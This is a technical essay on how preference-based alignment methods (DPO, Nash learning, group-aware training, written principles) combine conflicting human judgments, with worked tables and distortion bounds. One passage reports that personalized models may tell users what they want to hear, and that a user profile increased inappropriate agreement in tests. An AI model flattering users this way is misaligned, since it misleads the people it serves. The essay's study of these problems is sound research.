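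| Answer | Everyone answers honestly | The sixty pretend to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

Annotators prefer answer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. A would have won if annotators had compared only A and B, so adding a weak third answer reversed the order of A and B.

The last column shows that annotators have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty claim to prefer C to B, their favourite returns to first place. An annotator paid by the hour may not care enough to do this, but an organized group of users might.

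Borda count could be the better rule in this example, since it helps the forty, who may feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by their average benefit when hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. They also prove that no method can recover the average benefits in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. They don't assume that giving strong feelings more weight is always better, since a model that catered to whoever held the most extreme views could be dangerous.

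Gölz and colleagues ask how much benefit is lost in the worst case. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average benefit that any permitted policy could give, divided by the average benefit of the policy that the method produces. Benefits lie between 0 and 1, and a number *k* sets how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β.) If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

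$$D=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. With *k* = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 99.3% of the time, and *D* is about 2.5. In the worst case, people then get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had, however many of them the developer asks. The proof uses a population in which a small minority badly needs one particular answer and everyone else mildly prefers any of the others. The groups are sized so that every comparison splits evenly, which leaves nothing in the data to show which answer the minority needs.

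DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse than this limit. When the policy can move any distance from the reference model, their distortion is between roughly *k* and *D*² for large *k*. When it has to stay close, distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. The exponential growth depends on most comparisons involving an answer that the reference model almost never writes, which makes the scores inaccurate for the answers it does write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion is as bad when annotators compare the reference model's own answers. These results describe worst cases, and the loss with real annotators could be much smaller.

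Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge training methods by two standards from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices form a ranking without cycles, the scores follow that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both standards when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. They construct another rule that satisfies both.

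Training can overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this by comparing the limited reward model to a budget. Frequent comparisons and large differences between answers use up most of the budget, so the model can get a small difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it. They show that somewhat more flexible models, including small neural networks, can fail in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds that there may be no linear reward function that expresses the ranking people want.

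The failure of unanimity is mainly a problem for restricted reward models. Ge and colleagues note that with unrestricted scores, the Borda ranking respects unanimous preferences. But it can still overrule a majority, as the 60–40 table shows, so a larger reward model wouldn't fix that.

Hollender and Kraiczy find that, in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover every kind of difference between answers equally, ordinary training ranks one answer above another whenever all annotators prefer it. This suggests choosing the pairs of answers to compare more carefully instead of changing the loss, although the resulting ranking can still go against the majority.

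### Finding an answer that no other answer beats

The proposed replies address different parts of the problem. The table applies five policies to the 60 people who gain 1 from A and the 40 who gain 5 from B.

| Policy | Share of A | Total benefit | What the developer needs besides ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1, even reference model | 98% | 62 | Nothing |
| Matching the votes | 60% | 116 | A different penalty |
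| No other policy beats it (Nash learning) | 100% | 60 | A model of preferences between pairs |
| DPO on labels weighted by strength | 0% | 200 | Honest reports of strength |
| Each group gets its favourite | 60% | 260 | Every user's group |

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the score with a function *P* that reads two answers together and predicts how often people prefer the first. Such a function can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

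$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

In the three-annotator cycle, the solution is a policy that gives each answer a probability of one third, and no other policy beats this one in more than half of comparisons. If *P* is accurate, the solution no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Self-play methods approach this solution step by step. The policy writes several answers, *P* compares them with one another or with answers from an earlier version of the policy, and training makes the winners more likely. If the preferences form a cycle, a policy that always moved to the current winner would keep going from A to C to B and back to A, so the procedure has to average over many rounds or limit the size of each step.

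Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, *D*, regardless of which pairs annotators compared and how close the policy must stay to the reference model. This is a strong argument for choosing Nash learning over DPO when opinions are divided. But Nash learning follows majorities, and it can't measure how strong a preference is if people always choose their favourite. In the 60–40 case, it gives slightly less benefit than DPO.

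Nash learning can also need more comparisons. For 25 answers to a prompt, a reward model learns 25 scores, while a general preference function must learn preferences for 300 pairs. The Bradley-Terry assumption lets a developer predict most of those pairs from a few others, but Nash learning does not make that assumption.

### Richer labels and separate groups

Developers can ask annotators how strong their preferences are. Training could then multiply the loss by the reported strength, as Wang and colleagues did with their three levels. In the 60–40 case, if the majority reported a strength of 1 and the minority reported 5, B would win by 200 to 60. But people use such scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can claim to feel strongly.

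Recording which annotator made each comparison takes little effort and makes several other remedies possible. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated choices by one person would reveal how much each response benefits that person, apart from an arbitrary zero point. Even a few choices linked to the same person could, in principle, help identify a minority that anonymous labels hide. Common voting rules don't use these links, so the developer would also need a method that does.

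If nobody recorded the context, a developer can still look for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data, without labels showing which comparisons were about helpfulness and which about harm. The models output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The answer's text explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two parts separately, which indicated that the mixed data was missing context.

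Judging each answer by the bottom end of its range of scores also made the reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. The more cautious version did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was only two percentage points lower. This method needs a separate reward model.

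Giving different answers to different people avoids some conflicts. In the 60–40 case, a policy that is given each user's group achieves a total of 260, more than any single answer can. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to train one policy that takes the user's groups into account. The method's guarantee holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap.

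The researchers tested the group method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. With ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more benefit. With the group method, the distortion was 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers to arbitrary prompts, and the researchers' other experiment used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question.

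The theory makes the drawbacks clearer. The developer must know which groups every user belongs to, both in training and in use, which may mean asking about income, religion or health. Accuracy for a group depends on how many of its members made comparisons. If a group makes up 5% of users and the developer recruits annotators at random, reaching a given accuracy for that group takes about 20 times as many comparisons as for the whole population. Adding more groups does not by itself require many more comparisons. The developer can reduce the number needed by always including an answer from the current policy in the pair. With six possible answers, the guarantee then requires two thirds fewer comparisons, which is a theoretical argument for collecting some new ones. If group membership doesn't help predict what users want, the guarantee is no better than that of ordinary Nash learning.

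Models of individual preferences take this further but have less data. PRISM has about five conversations per participant. Roughly estimating how often one person prefers a friendly answer to a plain one takes about 25 comparisons, and people differ about many things besides tone. A personal model may also learn to tell users what they want to hear. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a user's profile before the question was enough to increase inappropriate agreement. Personal models also cannot settle disputes about answers that affect other people, such as how much to reveal about a dangerous chemical.

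### Settling disputes in writing

A developer can settle such disputes openly by writing a rule and training the model on it. The rule then applies to everyone and doesn't depend on which annotators happened to see the relevant pairs. Buyl and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, a project that took its principles from users instead of the developer.

Written principles don't end the disagreement, because people also disagree about which principle should take priority when two conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and show that pooling principles causes the same problems as pooling annotators' preferences. A reward model fitted to comparisons under two principles can give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

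Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. Courts develop precedents gradually and have time to review and correct bad ones, whereas a trained model can repeat an annotator's unexplained choice in millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues therefore want developers to measure and document how annotators resolve conflicts between principles. To do that for a contested rule, developers need human judgements of the cases where the principles conflict, and a record of who made them and which principle they put first.
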